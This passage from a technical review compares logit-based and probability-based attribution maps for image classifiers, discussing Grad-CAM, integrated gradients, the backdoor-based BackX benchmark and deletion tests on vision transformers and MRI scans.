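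exp(z_1) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2))

where z_1 is the logit of the top class and z_2 that of the runner-up. The runner-up's relative probability is 1 minus this value.

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test and blurred equally many pixels for both kinds of map, so neither could benefit from having a larger negative area. Their averages were:

| Class explained | Original image | Positive pixels kept, logit map | Positive pixels kept, probability map | Negative pixels kept, logit map | Negative pixels kept, probability map |
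|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping the runner-up class's positive pixels from the probability map usually put that class ahead of the top class, but keeping those from the logit map left it behind on average.

Wang and Wang had reported similar figures for birds: 0.752 and 0.845 for the top class, and 0.406 and 0.776 for the runner-up. They also used images of aircraft, food, flowers and cars, a second attribution method, and two other ways of replacing pixels. The probability map did better in all 120 comparisons.

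Another weakness of the runner-up's logit map is that keeping its negative pixels raised the runner-up's relative probability from 0.288 to 0.402, when the probability should have fallen. Blurring may explain part of the rise, because it removes details that distinguish the two species and so pushes the relative probability towards one half. A comparison with randomly chosen pixels would show how large this effect is, but neither set of published results includes this comparison.

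The choice of measure also favours the probability map. The relative probability equals σ(z_1 − z_2), so it depends only on the difference between two logits. When two classes hold nearly all the probability, the probability map is almost a map of that difference. The logit map explains only one of the two logits, and it might have outperformed the probability map if the researchers had recorded that logit after blurring.

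Although blurring much of a photograph is a large change, gradients computed at the original image correctly predicted which regions favoured each species, which the algebra alone does not show.

### Images with a confident prediction

Both teams used only images in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, so the top class's probability was always below 0.9. This excluded the confident predictions for which researchers most often recommend logits.

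Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated the Grad-CAM test on the remaining images, where the top class's score in the test averaged 0.985. Keeping each map's positive pixels gave 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the probability map, so the probability map no longer had an advantage. Keeping the negative pixels gave 0.442 with the logit map and 0.351 with the probability map, so the probability map was still better at finding evidence against the class, though by less than before.

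This result does not show that saturation is harmless. A score of 0.985 has almost no room to rise, so keeping the positive pixels could reveal little difference between the two maps. The test also uses only the sign of each pixel's value. The factor p_c(1 − p_c) that shrinks the probability map is never negative, so it cannot affect the result except through rounding. Nor does the test measure the main advantage of logits, which is that their maps keep a comparable scale from one image to another.

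Eriksson and colleagues suggest two reasons why the maps looked alike on these images. First, the runner-up often had a probability below 0.001 and was barely ahead of the third class. The weighted contrast then averages the maps of many rival classes, which largely cancel and leave something close to the logit map. Second, classes with higher logits tended to have larger gradients in a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. They estimate that the map of a dominant class can be three to four times as strong as the others.

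If the first reason is right, the maps become alike because there is no clear runner-up, not because the model is confident. The three-region classifier with weights multiplied by 5 is extremely confident, but dog is a clear runner-up and the maps still differ. The logit map is (15, 10, 5), while the contrast is almost exactly (0, 10, 0).

### Planting a known cause

In all these tests, nobody knows which pixels the network really uses. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, address this by training a network to respond to a pattern they choose, such as a watermark. They add this pattern, called a trigger, to a tenth of the training images and relabel those images as one chosen class. The trained network still classifies clean images well, but it assigns nearly every image with the trigger to the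 chosen class. On CIFAR-10, for example, its accuracy on clean images was 92.8 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for an ordinary network, and it assigned every image with a half-visible trigger to the chosen class.

The benchmark, BackX, scores a map in four steps:

1. Add the trigger to a clean image.
2. Draw the map for the planted class.
3. Select the highest-ranked pixels, as many as the trigger covers, and replace them with the same pixels from the clean image.
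4. Check whether the trigger's effect has gone.

A perfect map would restore the clean image. The repaired image has no grey or blurred patches, because every pixel comes from one of two versions of the same photograph.

Yang and colleagues measure the outcome in several ways. The attack success rate is the share of repaired images that the network still assigns to the planted class, so lower is better. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the map selected. A third measure gives the fraction of the trigger's effect that remains:

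(S_repaired − S_clean) / (S_triggered − S_clean)

S is the planted class's logit or probability. The result is 1 if the repair removed none of the effect and 0 if it removed all of it. A second, matching fraction measures how much of the true class's score has returned. This guards against maps that find pixels whose alteration disrupts the planted class without restoring the original prediction.

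The comparison covered nine attribution methods on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet). Grad-CAM and FullGrad tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while integrated gradients and three related methods did better with logits. For plain gradients, SmoothGrad and gradients combined with Grad-CAM, the better target varied when measured by attack success rate. Both these gradient methods and the integration methods had higher trigger recall with logits.

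These preferences held whether Yang and colleagues measured the remaining effect in logits or in probabilities, whereas in the three-region example the winner depended on which score was recorded. This is probably because the trigger is evidence for only one class, so removing it changes both the logit and the probability. Fur, in contrast, raises the logits for cat and dog together. BackX is therefore a good test of whether a map finds evidence unique to one class, but it is of little use for deciding how maps should treat evidence that several classes share.

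The Grad-CAM result also may not apply to the method as people normally use it, because the researchers omitted its final ReLU.

The paper's main text says that the integration methods explain logits in the later benchmarks, but an appendix says that they explain probabilities. This inconsistency makes the paper's overall ranking of methods hard to interpret, although it doesn't affect the direct comparison of the two targets.

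Another result conflicts with the algebra. Yang and colleagues report that, for Grad-CAM-type methods, the contrastive scores proposed by Wang and Wang did worse than the probability, which was Yang and colleagues' chosen target. But for Grad-CAM without a ReLU, the weighted contrast and the probability rank all pixels identically. If Yang and colleagues used the weighted contrast, the difference must come from the implementation or from rounding.

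### Does the choice matter less with more classes?

Yang and colleagues also found that the gap between logit and probability maps narrowed as the number of classes grew. They attribute this to the softmax, because each added class adds a term to its denominator, which makes the probabilities more even.

This explanation is doubtful. A network with 1,000 classes can be just as confident as one with 10, and their ImageNet network assigned 99.8 percent of images with a half-visible trigger to the planted class. A larger denominator would also change only the scale of a gradient map. The extra classes would change its pattern only if they altered the contrast.

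The rivals' gradients could cancel one another, as in the confident bird photographs. If all rivals are equally probable and their gradients have the same length but unrelated directions, the average of n gradients is about 1/√n as long as each one. That is a third as long for the 9 rivals in CIFAR-10 but only 3 percent as long for the 999 in ImageNet, where the contrast would be almost the same as the logit map. But if a single rival dominates, its gradient does not cancel, no matter how many other classes there are.

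The three image sets also differ in more than their number of classes. ImageNet photographs are much larger than those in CIFAR-10, and the networks were not all the same size. A cleaner test would use one ImageNet network and one set of photographs, and compute the softmax over only some of the classes. The logit maps would stay the same, so any change in the gap would come from the choice of competing classes.

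### A conflicting result for integrated gradients

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (May 2026) reports the opposite preference for an integration method. Its spectral version of integrated gradients adds broad structures first and fine detail later, instead of brightening the whole image evenly along the path. As a check, the researchers repeated their evaluation with the logit in place of the probability.

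The experiments used a measure called DiffID, which is the average score during an insertion test minus the average score during a deletion test. A good map produces a high average on insertion and a low one on deletion. Damaged images can distort both averages, and the subtraction is meant to cancel the distortion.

Switching the target from probabilities to logits lowered DiffID in all nine combinations of three networks and three sets of images, by 0.129 on average. With probabilities, the spectral method averaged about 0.41 and ordinary integrated gradients about 0.29, so this drop was slightly larger than the improvement from the new path.

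The paper adds that the ranking of methods did not change. That can only be true if the other methods' scores fell too, because a drop of 0.129 would have taken the spectral method's score to about 0.28, below that of ordinary integrated gradients and well below its closest competitor's average of 0.39. The researchers must therefore have recomputed the other methods with logits as well, although they mention repeating only their own.

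DiffID records the model's confidence, so it may favour maps of the probability. The three-region classifier shows how strong this effect can be. If we add and remove one region at a time, the result depends entirely on the recorded score:

| Map that sets the order | DiffID, recording the probability | DiffID, recording the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit map (fur, face, grass) | 0.08 | 1.33 |
| Probability map (face, fur, grass) | 0.28 | 0.67 |

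The match is especially close for integrated gradients, because its attributions for the probability add up to the same increase in probability that an insertion test tracks when it starts from a blank image.

The recorded score is therefore a likely cause of the conflict, but probably not the only one. In BackX, integration methods did better with logits even when the researchers measured success by probability. The two studies also differ in what a map should highlight. Of the three image sets in the spectral study, one contains 37 breeds of pet and another contains 102 kinds of flower. The classes within each of these sets share much of their evidence, so removing shared evidence from a map should help there. In BackX, the trigger belongs to only one class. DiffID also includes scores for images with most of their pixels missing, whereas BackX replaces only an area the size of the trigger.

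One could test how the recorded score affects the comparison by making spectral maps for both targets and computing DiffID twice for each map, once with the probability and once with the logit. If logit maps won when DiffID recorded the logit, the nine losses would be weak evidence about which map is better. If logit maps still lost, a better explanation would be the noise that integrated gradients picks up where a logit has levelled off.

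### Vision transformers and medical images

Nearly all these measurements come from convolutional networks. Eriksson and colleagues also tried a vision transformer on photographs of food, but judged the maps only by eye. With either target, most of the Grad-CAM maps seemed unrelated to the image. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which traces how information moves between patches of the image, worked better. For a plate of pad thai and rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and explaining the probability instead of the logit made the difference clearer. The two targets gave similar maps for a photograph of sushi with one dominant class and many weak rivals, which again fits the idea that rivals cancel when none stands out.

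A preference for logits or probabilities measured on convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks of both types and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. The study did not compare target scores, but its finding makes it risky to assume that Grad-CAM also works better with probabilities on a transformer.

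The way researchers remove pixels can hide differences between attribution maps. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. When they replaced patches with black, the average confidence during deletion (lower is better) was between 0.346 and 0.358 for every attribution method, and 0.355 for a random order. When they instead made the network ignore the removed patches, the random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336. A comparison of logit and probability maps that used black patches could therefore easily miss a real difference.

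Poolpol and colleagues also measured how much each method's maps depend on the class being explained. They averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that positive and negative values would not cancel, and repeated the test. Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. The score of GMAR, another method based on attention, hardly changed. If GMAR's maps are nearly the same for every class, subtracting the evidence for rival classes can do little to improve them, so the choice between logit and probability should matter much less for GMAR than for Grad-CAM.
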